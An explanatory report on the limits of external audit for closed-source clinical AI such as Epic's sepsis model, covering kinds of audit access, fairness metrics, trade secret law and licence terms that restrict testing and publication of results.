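# Closed-Source Clinical AI and the Limits on External Audit

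## Closed clinical AI and what an outside auditor needs to see

Closed clinical AI is software that informs patient care using a trained model whose internals the developer does not release. The internals are the parts that produce the output: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the code, the input features, the thresholds and the intermediate computations. Hospitals use this software to rank patients by risk, read scans and draft records. They mostly buy it from commercial vendors, often as part of a larger system they already run.

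An audit is a systematic check of a product, usually against criteria that the auditor sets in advance. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) single out one practical problem in auditing AI, which is how much access to the system an auditor needs for the result to be meaningful. An audit in a hospital should find out whether the product is accurate there, whether it is worse for some patients than for others and why, and whether its answers will change after the next update. Each of these questions requires a different kind of access to the product.

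### A risk score, an image reader and a note-writer

A risk score is a number that software in the electronic health record calculates from what staff have entered in a patient's chart. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American records company Epic Systems, produces such a score to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara is software that checks mammograms for breast cancer. A large Swedish screening trial used version 1.7.0, as Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. The software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read images that scored 10, and one read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening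 missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with the usual two radiologists. This showed that the software did no worse, within the trial's margin. The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline is the same difference, and chance alone could account for it. In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-aided reading that is due to include nearly 700,000 women, as CNA reports in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

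Language models have brought a third kind of product. CHAI's *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024), from an American coalition of health systems, technology firms and patient advocates, lists clinical note taking among the uses of health AI. A note-writing assistant such as Abridge or Microsoft's Dragon Copilot records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the chart entry, which the clinician corrects and signs. The output is prose, so there is no score to compare with what later happened to the patient. The draft might omit a symptom or include a drug nobody mentioned, and someone has to check it against the recording to find such errors.

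### From a patient's chart to an alert

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever, and the hospital runs version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Nurses and the laboratory enter her temperature, blood pressure, blood counts, past diagnoses and drugs in her chart, and the model uses these as inputs.

The software converts the inputs into features, the quantities that the model takes. Version 2 has 66 features, drawn from 900 candidate variables (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). This step also depends on the hospital. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Epic defined the inputs and the hospital's team matched them to the local records (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).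 A bad match would distort the woman's score even if the model were sound.

The weights come next. Version 2 is a large set of decision trees. Each tree runs the features through a short series of yes-or-no tests (is the patient's heart rate above a certain value?) and ends in a small number. The software combines these numbers into a score from 0 to 100. Training sets the tests and the numbers. Epic supplies a general version, which the Tufts hospitals used in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, but a hospital can also train the model on its own patients, as Dutta and colleagues did with about 250,000 hospital visits. Two hospitals with the same product may therefore be running different weights, so one can learn less from an audit of the other than it might expect.

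The software writes a new score every 15 minutes. The score is a ranking, so a 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation at Tufts. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model at four health systems and found that the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another. If the woman's score climbs to 28, it sets off an alert at a threshold of 14 but not at 37.

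| Step | Vendor | Hospital | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (her chart) | Only if the hospital shares it | Sees it all | Sees nothing |
| Features | Chose them | Can usually see them, may not be free to publish them | Broad categories at most |
| Weights | Has the general version | Depends on product and contract | Sees nothing |
| Score | Only if the hospital shares it | Stores it in the record | Only if the hospital shares it |
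| Threshold | Knows what it recommended | Sets it | Only if the hospital publishes it |
| Alert, and what staff did next | Only if the hospital shares it | Sees it | Only if the hospital shares it |

Hospitals that buy closed models like Epic's can see much of what is kept from the public. When a 2021 study criticised version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, TechTarget quoted an Epic spokesperson as replying that administrators could see the "full mathematical formula and model inputs" on their own systems. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) adds that clinicians could hover over the score to see which parameters went into it. Hospital researchers may still be barred from publishing such details. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical…*, evaluated a different Epic model at Duke University's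 hospitals, one that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. They explain that they are not allowed to list its variables or weights, and they blurred the risk variables in a screenshot at Epic's request.

A vendor can make a different choice about what to disclose. The inputs to the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a rival product authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), are public. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* names all of them, twelve required and ten optional.

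### Closed is not the same as unexplainable

People often confuse two problems by calling both closed and unexplainable models "black boxes". A closed model's developer withholds its internals, while an unexplainable model is too complex for a person to follow even when all its internals are visible.

Duke's readmission model is closed but quite explainable. It is a penalised regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone with the variables and weights could work out on paper why a patient scored 40. Gallagher and colleagues saw the variables and noticed that one was whether anyone had ever ordered an electrocardiogram for the patient, which a reader without the list could not have spotted. Nearly every inpatient at Duke has had an electrocardiogram, so the variable probably has little effect on scores there.

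Neural networks, the usual design for image readers and language models, are harder to interpret. A network may have millions or billions of weights, and hardly any of them corresponds to something a radiologist would recognise. If the developer published them all, the model would no longer be closed and outsiders could run tests that are impossible today, but they still would not know why one mammogram scored 10 and the next one 9. The trees in version 2 of the sepsis model fall in between, since a person can read any one tree but will struggle with the sum of a great many.

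Some closed products display an explanation beside the output, but an auditor who cannot see the computation has little way to check that the explanation matches the computation. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

### Kinds of access

With stored-score access, the auditor sees outputs that the product already gave for real patients, linked to their records. The sepsis studies above worked this way. The auditor can measure how accurate the product was at that hospital and whether it did worse for some groups of patients, as long as the records identify the groups and each group has enough cases. The auditor cannot find out what the 71-year-old woman would have scored with a different heart rate. Because the scores come from past use, the auditor also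 has to wait for new ones to accumulate after an update.

Query access, or black-box access, lets the auditor submit chosen inputs and see the outputs, but not the steps between them. The auditor can change one entry in the woman's chart, hold the rest fixed and watch the score, or run the same thousand charts through the old and new versions before the update is used on any patient. Cen and Alur regard this as the minimum an auditor should have, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is too little for a rigorous audit. One weakness is that querying a whole product does not reveal which component caused an error. If a note-writing assistant's draft contains the wrong dose, the auditor cannot tell whether the speech recogniser mistranscribed it or the language model introduced it.

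White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and run computations on them. The auditor can inspect the activations, which are the intermediate values a given input produces, and the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. The auditor can then trace how the model arrived at an output. Grey-box access gives only a partial view, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word.

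Outside-the-box access covers how the developer made the model and how customers use it, including training data, methods, code, documentation and internal tests. White-box access does not include this information, and some questions cannot be answered without it. Epic's index of a patient's risk of dying within a year comes with a model brief that is available to customers but not to the public. The brief warns that the index may work less well for cancer patients because records seldom hold the stage of a cancer in a form the software can use. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* reports that warning but could not establish whether the deaths in the training data came from a high-quality source such as the National Death Index. The source matters because those deaths are the model's label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. If the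 records missed people who died at home, the model learned that such patients survive, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the mistake.

| Access | Accurate here? | Worse for some patients? | Why? | Different after an update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | Yes, for past patients | Yes, in large enough groups | Hints only | Only once new scores exist |
| Queries | Yes, with local cases to submit | Yes, and one input can be varied at a time | Which inputs matter | Yes, by rerunning the same cases |
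| White-box | Yes, with local cases | Yes, with local cases | How the model computes the output | Yes, and what changed inside |
| Outside-the-box | Only the vendor's tests elsewhere | Only if the vendor checked | What the data and label taught it | Perhaps, from the vendor's plans |

### Who audits, and who lets them in

Cen and Alur classify auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors work for the organisation under audit, external auditors have a contract with it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, are neither employed nor contracted by it. A hospital's analysts do not fit neatly into these categories, because they are outside the vendor but work for its paying customer.

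Those analysts get access through the hospital's licence, which may also restrict what they publish. Academics usually get access the same way, and many of them are the same people. The teams at Duke, Tufts and Mass General Brigham all studied software that their own institutions ran. Sometimes the vendor volunteers more information. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 video meeting with two Epic employees as their source for Epic's internal test results for version 2.

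Regulators can demand material where a statute lets them. An expert in a lawsuit sees what the judge orders the vendor to hand over, normally under a duty of confidentiality. A paid assessor sees what the client agrees to show, and the client may well be the vendor. Apart from regulators and court experts, auditors who want the deepest access generally need the vendor's consent, which makes it awkward for them to publish unfavorable findings.

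### What the numbers mean

Audit measures are simple to define but easy to misread. In this invented example, a sepsis score was applied to two groups of 1,000 patients each, and 100 patients in each group had sepsis.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, alert | 80 | 40 |
| Sepsis, no alert (missed) | 20 | 60 |
| No sepsis, alert (false alarm) | 80 | 40 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 820 | 860 |
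| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 91.1% | 95.6% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all patients whom the software classified correctly, and it is the same in both groups. Sensitivity is the share of people with sepsis who set off an alert. It differs between the groups because the software missed 20 cases in group A and 60 in group B. Specificity is the share of people without sepsis who set off no alert, and the false positive rate is the share of them who did. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right. It is also the same in both groups, so a nurse who sees only the alerts would find them equally trustworthy in both and would not learn of the extra missed cases in group B.

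Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people in group A had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 8 correct alerts and about 88 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop from 50% to roughly 8%. For the same reason, when a disease is more common in one group than in another, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value cannot all be equal across the groups if the score produces any false alarms. An auditor who tests for fairness has to decide which of the three matters most.

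Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of falling ill, about 20 of them will. If 35 out of 100 such patients in one group fall ill, the model understates that group's risk.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The result depends on which scores the auditor counts. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest relevant score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them.

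The AUC also ignores the threshold, which makes it a poor guide to missed cases. If every score in group B fell by ten points, the AUC within that group would stay the same, but fewer of its sick patients would reach the threshold. Something similar appears in the Tufts data at a threshold of 25. The AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.86 for those aged 34 to 69, but sensitivity was 35% in the younger group and 59% in the older. Only 54 of the youngest patients' stays involved sepsis, so the 35% is a rough figure. Patients over 69 had the lowest AUC, 0.75, and the highest sensitivity, 67%. An auditor who relied on AUC would therefore worry about the oldest patients, even though the score missed a larger share of cases among the youngest.

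Published fairness checks do not always count the missed cases in each group. Wong and colleagues compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major disparity beyond what differing sepsis rates would explain. They reported each group's sepsis rate, typical scores and AUC, but a gap in missed cases like the one between groups A and B may not show up in any of those measures.

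## Trade secrecy: what the law protects and why developers rely on it

A developer of closed clinical AI can protect its model as a trade secret without applying for protection. A patent requires an application, an examiner's approval and a published description of the invention, and it expires twenty years after filing. Trade secret protection has no fixed term but ends once the information becomes generally known, so a vendor that publishes its weights cannot later claim them as a trade secret.

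### The legal test

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The federal definition, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including formulas, compilations, programs and codes. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, breaks the definition into three requirements. First, people who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to find it out readily by proper means. Second, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Third, the information must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

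*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets nearly the same test, with two details that matter for clinical models. A collection of information can be secret even if every item in it is well known, as long as people in the field do not know the precise combination. Under the directive's preamble, information counts as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business interests or ability to compete.

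Neither law gives the owner a monopoly on the information. American law forbids people to acquire a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a promise of confidentiality. It also forbids them to disclose a secret without consent when they know they have a duty to keep it. A court can order violators to stop and to pay damages, plus up to twice that amount if they acted wilfully and maliciously. The ban on disclosure is more likely to affect hospital researchers than the ban on theft. The Duke team saw the variables in Epic's readmission model lawfully, but if the list is a trade secret, publishing it without Epic's consent would probably have been misappropriation.

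### Which parts of a clinical model qualify

Model weights fit the definition of a trade secret best. They are expensive to produce, hardly anyone outside the company knows them, and a rival with a copy could soon have the model running. They can stay secret even if hundreds of hospitals have the software, provided the vendor binds each hospital to confidentiality.

A compilation of training data can qualify as a trade secret. A patient and the hospital both know the patient's blood pressure, but a rival cannot easily assemble a million such records with reliable diagnoses attached. The vendor may not own the data, though, since a hospital that supplied the records may have kept its rights in them. In Europe, a separate database right can also apply if someone invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the data, according to *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property,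 and human rights* (van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 laws and treaties.

The feature list's status as a trade secret is less clear. Every clinician knows that heart rate matters in sepsis, but Epic's choice of 66 features from 900 candidates could still be a secret as a combination. The Sepsis ImmunoScore's 22 inputs are public, so its makers could not claim that combination as a secret.

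The case for treating thresholds as trade secrets is weaker. The threshold of 25 that Epic recommended to Tufts is of little use to a rival that cannot compute the score, and a published paper already reports it.

Validation results are the hardest to classify. A company's unpublished tests may qualify as trade secrets, because a rival could learn from them which approaches failed or which weaknesses to point out to customers. A bad result might also meet the European preamble's description of commercial value, since disclosing it would hurt the vendor's business. But that harm would come from customers learning that the product is poor, not from a rival copying it. If a hospital tests the product on its own patients, the results are the hospital's work, and the vendor would normally need a contract term to stop the hospital from publishing them.

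### Finding out or revealing a secret lawfully

Both laws allow people to arrive at the same information independently. They also generally allow reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by examining it. Under the American statute, reverse engineering is not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), from an American Bar Association handbook, adds that all state trade secret laws permit it. The European Union's directive lets people study, test or take apart a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid duty not to.

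So an auditor could submit thousands of invented charts to a sepsis model and infer which entries change the score without misappropriating a trade secret. The licence is more likely to be the obstacle, since it may forbid reverse engineering.

Both legal systems also protect some people who reveal a secret deliberately. In the European Union, a court must dismiss a claim against someone who exposed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the public interest, or who was exercising the right to freedom of expression, which includes journalism. A further exception covers any "legitimate interest" that the law recognises, and van Kessel and colleagues note that the term is open to interpretation by the courts.

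It is unclear how much the exceptions to trade secret protection would help an auditor with an ordinary finding. Hiding failed tests from a regulator is probably wrongdoing, but a vendor may not have broken any rule if its model misses sepsis more often in younger patients. An auditor who published the model's feature list to explain that difference would have to persuade a court that an exception applied.

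American federal law has a narrower exception. Section 1833(b) of title 18 gives immunity to an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It also covers court filings made under seal. An employee could rely on it to show the FDA a concealed test result, but not to post the result online.

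### Why secrecy and not patents

Companies traditionally patent what a rival could learn by taking the product apart, and keep the rest secret. A model on the vendor's servers is difficult to take apart. Rai, Sharma and Silcox point out in *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software* that reconstructing such a model from its responses gets harder as models become more complex, and that the vendor may find it easier to detect the attempt.

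Patents had also become less dependable. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the US Supreme Court invalidated patents on a method of adjusting a drug's dose according to the level of a breakdown product in the patient's body, because the method claimed a law of nature. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it held that an abstract idea does not become patentable merely because a computer carries it out. A sepsis model is open to both objections because it uses an algorithm to exploit a natural correlation between test results and disease.

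Rai and colleagues cite a study in which the US patent office rejected 32% of applications for medical diagnostics in the month after *Mayo*, up from 7% before. They knew of no equivalent count for clinical machine learning. They also note that later patent office guidance seems to have reduced rejections of computer-related inventions, so the legal doubt may have been greatest in the years just after the rulings.

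The law professor Nicholson Price had expected firms to respond with secrecy. *Black-Box Medicine* and Price (2015) both discuss "black-box medicine", meaning medicine guided by algorithms whose reasoning people cannot follow. *Big Data, Patents, and the Future of Medicine* (Price, 2016) divides its cost into collecting data, developing algorithms and validating them. Each produces information that others can use for free once it is public, so firms will invest too little unless something protects their returns.

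Price accepts that developers need a reward, but thinks secrecy is a poor way to provide it. Secrecy keeps other researchers from building on the data. Outside checks also matter more than usual here, because there is no known biological mechanism for judging whether the model makes sense. Price proposes treating large health datasets as infrastructure and putting substantial public effort into building them.

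Stronger patents might not open up these products very much. Price argues in *Expired Patents, Trade Secrets, and Stymied Competition* that patents disclose little and often cover only one piece of what a company sells. *Risk Regulation and Innovation* explains that the same invention can be protected by both a patent and trade secrecy, because patent offices and courts find the disclosure rules too expensive to police. Simon and Sichelman describe how trade secrecy can preserve a company's control over data even after its patent has expired. This problem had already arisen in genetic testing, where Vorhaus (2012), in *Myriad Updates*, reported concerns that sole providers of a test were building private databases containing information that doctors elsewhere needed to interpret a patient's genes.

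Patents may help indirectly, by making developers more comfortable publishing elsewhere. QuantX, a program that helps radiologists find breast cancer on MRI scans, came out of work at the University of Chicago. Its patents contain no details of the learning algorithm or the trained model. But after a patent application in November 2010, the Chicago team published a paper describing a network with 12 features. Rai and colleagues suspect the application made publishing easier.

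### What developers told the Duke researchers

Rai and colleagues, all at Duke University, interviewed 26 people at 17 organisations: venture capital firms, large and small developers, and healthcare providers that buy the software. They also took investment figures from the PitchBook database in December 2019 and collected the public documents on four image-reading products that the FDA had authorised through its de novo route, which is for devices with no earlier equivalent.

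Every investor and developer interviewed called training data a key competitive asset, and most considered it the most important one. They would share summaries of the data, including figures for demographic subgroups, but not the data itself. All but one would have withheld it from the FDA unless the agency made disclosure a condition of reaching the market. Those who discussed the trained model wanted to protect its details too. One small developer wanted to withhold even the number of layers in a network from the FDA.

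Developers faced little pressure to disclose more. None knew of a case in which the FDA had asked for full training data. The healthcare providers agreed that they did not necessarily need details of the model, and one remarked that even major health systems may lack the staff to use them. Another doubted that a developer would share those details even under a non-disclosure agreement. Providers also put little emphasis on independent validation, especially for lower-risk products or when they planned to run their own tests.

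Firms could apparently raise money without secure patents, since investment in this type of software grew 26-fold between 2014 and 2019. From 2014 to 2018 it grew 14-fold, compared with 26-fold for AI used in drug development, where a company can patent the resulting drug. Rai and colleagues do not claim that patents caused the difference, because regulation and insurance also differed between the two fields. They conclude that patents may be helpful but are not essential.

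The sample was small, came partly through contacts, and reflects the market around 2019. The interviews show what people in the industry said they valued, but they don't measure how much disclosure would have harmed them. However, the public documents on the four products fit the interviews, since they contain more about testing than about training.

| Product and use | Training data | Training method | Tests |
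|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX, breast MRI | 543 images, with patients' ages but not race or ethnicity | Described in a 2011 paper, perhaps for a different version | Some on the training cases; also 111 separate cases read by 19 radiologists |
| ContaCT, stroke scans | Nothing found | Type of network known only from outside clinicians' abstracts | 300 scans from two sites |
| IDx-DR, diabetic eye disease | Nothing found | Outlined in published papers | 900 patients at 10 primary care sites |
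| OsteoDetect, wrist fractures | 34,990 X-rays in a 2018 paper, perhaps for a different version | Described in the same paper | 1,000 images, possibly from the same source as the training data; 400 cases read by 24 clinicians |

The FDA's summary for ContaCT did not describe the patients whose scans were used in testing, and the agency appears to have redacted some details of those scans as trade secrets.

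### The developers' case

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects a company's investment. A company may spend years obtaining records, paying specialists to label them and running trials. If it then had to publish the model, a rival could copy it for almost nothing and charge less, and other companies would have little reason to invest. Patents are uncertain, so developers rely on secrecy to make the investment worthwhile. Publication could also help attackers, who can use a model's weights to calculate small changes to an image that reverse the output. It could expose sensitive patient information too, because some models memorise parts of their training records.

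The Duke study gives the economic argument some support, since investors and developers treated data and model details as central to their advantage. The growth in investment is weaker evidence because it took place while secrecy was available, so it cannot show what would have happened without secrecy. The makers of OsteoDetect and IDx-DR published a good deal about their methods and still brought products to market, which suggests that a company can disclose more than most did.

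Security is a good reason not to post weights on the internet, but a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor who works on a secured machine under a duty of confidentiality. It is no reason to withhold a table of error rates, because an attacker would learn very little from it.

Privacy is a serious concern, but companies may also find it a convenient justification for secrecy. Rai and colleagues observe that the public may accept it more readily than competitive advantage, which their interviewees focused on. Outsiders can also check a model without publishing patients' records. Ford and Price (2016), in *Privacy and Accountability in Black-Box Medicine*, propose security requirements, limits on how people may collect, use and disclose patient information, and independent gatekeepers who control what passes between a model's developers and those who verify it.

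### The case for open algorithms

Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, who specialize in prediction models, took the opposite position in 2019. They argue in *Predictive analytics in health care* that developers should make the algorithm behind any medical prediction public so that others can test it on new patients, compare its performance between places and over time, and update it. They consider hiding an algorithm for commercial gain unethical because nobody can then assess whether it works as advertised or monitor when and how it changes. They want clinical guidelines to recommend only publicly available algorithms.

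Trade secrecy limits testing of clinical models but does not prevent it. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of version 2 of Epic's proprietary sepsis model at four health systems. Such tests require a customer's cooperation, though, and the testers depend on the vendor to learn what an update changed. Secrecy is a greater obstacle to repairs. If a hospital finds that a closed model understates risk for some of its patients, it can adjust its threshold, but it may be unable to correct the model or give other hospitals a corrected version.

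Van Calster and colleagues insist on software that lets others run hard-to-interpret machine learning models. Such software would be enough for much of the testing they want, even if it did not show the weights, so a developer could meet part of their demand without revealing the model's internals to rivals.

There are also practical arguments for openness in language models. A hospital that runs an openly released medical model on its own machines can avoid sending consultations to an outside company, keep one version in use while it tests the next, and let researchers examine the weights. If the model is closed and runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital needs the vendor's cooperation for all of this.

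Open release leaves other problems unsolved. With a free model, it may be unclear who will pay for the servers, test the model in the clinic and take responsibility for its errors. Developers often release weights without the training data, which gives an auditor white-box access but little of the outside-the-box information. A company that builds a note-writing assistant on another firm's closed model may have no weights to release.

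### Releasing results without releasing the model

A developer loses far more by releasing some items than others, though much of this argument treats disclosure as all or nothing. A rival with the weights could run the model without paying for the data or the training. From a table of the model's sensitivity by age and sex, a rival could learn how good the product was, but it would still have to build its own. All four products in the Duke study reached the market with at least some of their test results in public FDA documents.

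It is hard to see why the law should encourage innovation by protecting a vendor from sales it loses when buyers learn of a poor test result, since those buyers simply know more about the product. There is better reason to keep individual test cases secret, because publishing them could expose patient information and let other developers train on them, which would make them unreliable for future tests.

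Several proposals rely on this difference. Rai and colleagues propose that developers of low- and moderate-risk software publish rigorous performance data and summaries of the training data, training process and model. For the riskiest products, the FDA might also ask for the full training data and source code, which it could keep confidential. *Trust, but Verify*, a white paper from the same team (Silcox, Rai and Sharma), suggests making up for details that a company will not share by testing the software within the planned workflow and by showing clinicians how certain each result is or which factors counted most.

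*From metric to model* makes a similar proposal for commercial AI in consumer neuroscience, the study of how people's brains respond to products and advertising. Companies could keep their weights secret, but if they claim that a model works, they should disclose the type of model, its inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict and its results in external validation. In medicine, the outcome would be especially useful to an auditor. Silcox and colleagues describe an algorithm that was meant to find patients at risk of serious illness but had learned to predict their healthcare costs. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores and cut the number it identified for extra help by more than half. If the developer had disclosed that the model predicted costs, an auditor would have known to check for this kind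 of bias, and a rival would have learned very little about how to copy the model.

*Psychiatric pharmacogenomics* discusses commercial tests that use a patient's genes to recommend psychiatric drugs. Clinicians who cannot see how a test weights each gene-drug pair will struggle to judge whether it relies too heavily on weak evidence. National reviews have repeatedly called for the algorithms to be more transparent before public insurers pay for the tests.

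It also matters who selects the results. *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models* describes a company that promoted a score for predicting common chronic diseases from socioeconomic data. The company reported success among the 10% of people with the highest scores and the 10% with the lowest, but did not describe how it performed for the other 80%.

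## Licence terms and hosting: what a customer or auditor may do with the software

Hospitals license closed clinical AI rather than owning it. The licence controls who may use the software, what they may copy and what they may tell others. Some licence terms are stricter than trade secret law, which generally permits reverse engineering. Where the software runs also matters to an auditor, because permission to test a model is of little use if the vendor can replace it during the test.

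Vendors and hospitals seldom publish their contracts, but public bodies sometimes do. The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Statewide Contract No. 23023 Electronic Health Records Solution* (2024) is an agreement with Epic that state agencies and public universities can use to buy Epic's records system. It includes a model purchase order with the licence terms, though each buyer can change them. Several other vendors post their standard terms online.

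### Clauses that limit an audit

Suppose a hospital that licensed its sepsis model on the Washington terms asks a university team to check whether the score misses more cases among young adults, as it did at Tufts.

The team first needs access to the software. Under the Washington contract, the hospital must limit access to its affiliates in the United States. A separate clause deals with third parties that help with the hospital's operations, such as by installing the software, but it does not obviously describe an independent auditor. The simplest solution is for the hospital's own analysts to run the test and give the team the scores. Acumen's *Epic Pass-Through Terms* (2025), which apply to medical practices that get Epic's software through the reseller Acumen, also forbid anyone to use it from outside the United States unless Epic agrees in writing, so without that agreement even a practice's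 own statistician could not log in from London to check a result.

Another clause could exclude some of the people best qualified to audit the software. If the hospital learns that someone with access is helping to develop software that overlaps with Epic's without Epic's consent, it must end that person's access or make sure the work stops. It must also keep people who have seen Epic's confidential information out of any such project. Under the contract, development includes testing software and writing requirements for it. These terms are meant to stop customers from building a copy of Epic's software. But many academics who could audit a sepsis model also build their own models, and they would have to choose between auditing and building or ask Epic for an exception.

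Next, the team needs a copy that it can test without disturbing patient care. The Washington contract allows copies for testing, backup, recovery and training. The *Software License and Maintenance Agreement* (2022) from ESO, which makes software for ambulance services and hospitals, allows copies only for backup and archiving. The *Client Master Agreement* from Veradigm, a records company, forbids customers to install its software on hardware they do not own or lease, or outside the licensed facilities, without written permission. Without that permission, a hospital with similar terms could not give the university a sealed container to run on the university's own server.

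All three licences ban reverse engineering. The ban clearly covers decompiling, or turning machine code back into code a programmer can read. It is less clear whether it covers submitting invented charts to see how the score changes. The Washington contract makes the customer responsible for all final testing, so Epic could hardly object if a hospital checked whether the score rises with heart rate. Epic would have a much stronger case if the hospital submitted 100,000 charts and used the scores to build a working imitation. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American coalition of healthcare organisations and suppliers, offers hospitals sample contract language for AI products in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). One sample explicitly forbids the customer from trying to extract the model.

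Under Directive 2009/24/EC on computer programs, a licensed user in the European Union may observe, study and test a program while running it as the licence allows, to work out the ideas behind it. A contract term that removes this right is void. American courts have often given users less freedom by enforcing bans on reverse engineering.

The hospital's own staff may see more than the university team can. Under the Washington contract, Epic may give a customer source code, the human-readable version of a program. Only people on a list that the hospital's chief information officer has approved may see it, and they may use it only for maintenance and the hospital's own additions to the software. Showing it to the university team would require Epic's written consent, which Epic typically gives only under an agreement that also binds the outsider. Epic can later stop providing source code and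 tell the hospital to delete what it has.

Suppose the team finds that the score misses young adults more often because of one input. The confidentiality clause forbids the hospital from disclosing Epic's confidential information without consent, unless a law or court order requires it. The team might therefore be free to publish that the score misses young adults more often, but not which input explains it. The Duke researchers were in a similar position with Epic's readmission model.

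Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. Lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose published benchmarks embarrassed the database company Oracle. An ordinary confidentiality clause can have the same effect. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause requires each side to keep the other's confidential information, including performance benchmarks, secret for a suggested five years after the contract ends. A vendor could argue that the error rates a hospital measures are benchmarks of the vendor's product. A hospital that copied the sample unchanged could therefore end up restricting its own researchers, even though the council's guide is meant to protect hospitals.

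Liability terms do not block any step of the audit, but they affect who has a reason to pay for it. In the Washington contract, Epic disclaims any warranty of accuracy. With a few exceptions, neither side can owe the other more than the fees the customer paid Epic in the previous 18 months, and each must bring a claim within 12 months of when it first arose. If a model missed cases for two years before anyone checked, the hospital might have lost its claim against Epic. The hospital therefore has a good reason to test early, but it may be reluctant to publish the results, because a patient's lawyer could use the audit as evidence that the hospital knew about the problem.

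### The Cures Act rule on communications

Federal law overrides some of these restrictions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to a rule that limits how far developers can stop people from discussing health software certified under the programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). The records company NextGen told customers in its *Important Communications Condition and Maintenance of Certification Notice* that some vendors were known to have "gag clauses" in their contracts.

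The rule, set out in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, protects communication about six subjects:

- the software's usability
- its security
- its interoperability, meaning how well it exchanges data with other systems
- users' experiences with it
- how people have used it
- the developer's business practices in exchanging health records

According to ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020), usability includes alerts and clinical decision support, and users' experiences include anything that could affect how well the software performs. People may also describe ways the software did not work as the developer had represented. A hospital should therefore be able to publish the finding that an alert missed 65% of sepsis cases among its youngest patients.

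The protection is strongest for safety reports. If the communication concerns one of the six subjects, a developer may not stop anyone from telling a government agency, an accreditation organisation or a patient safety organisation about an unsafe condition, even if the report contains confidential information. The same protection applies to disclosures required by law and to reports to the authorities about cybersecurity threats, unlawful practices or breaches of the certification rules. The team could send Epic's feature list to the FDA if it needed the list to explain a hazard, but this protection would not let it publish the list in a journal.

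For other communications, the developer can impose limited restrictions. It may restrict its own employees and contractors, which could include an auditor it has hired. It may protect its intellectual property, as long as the restriction is no broader than necessary and does not prevent fair use of copyrighted material, and it may limit people to the screenshots they need to make their point. Most importantly for auditors, it may restrict disclosure of anything users cannot readily see. ONC gives source code, software documentation and background algorithms as examples, so a developer can probably keep a customer from publishing the model's weights or its confidential model brief.

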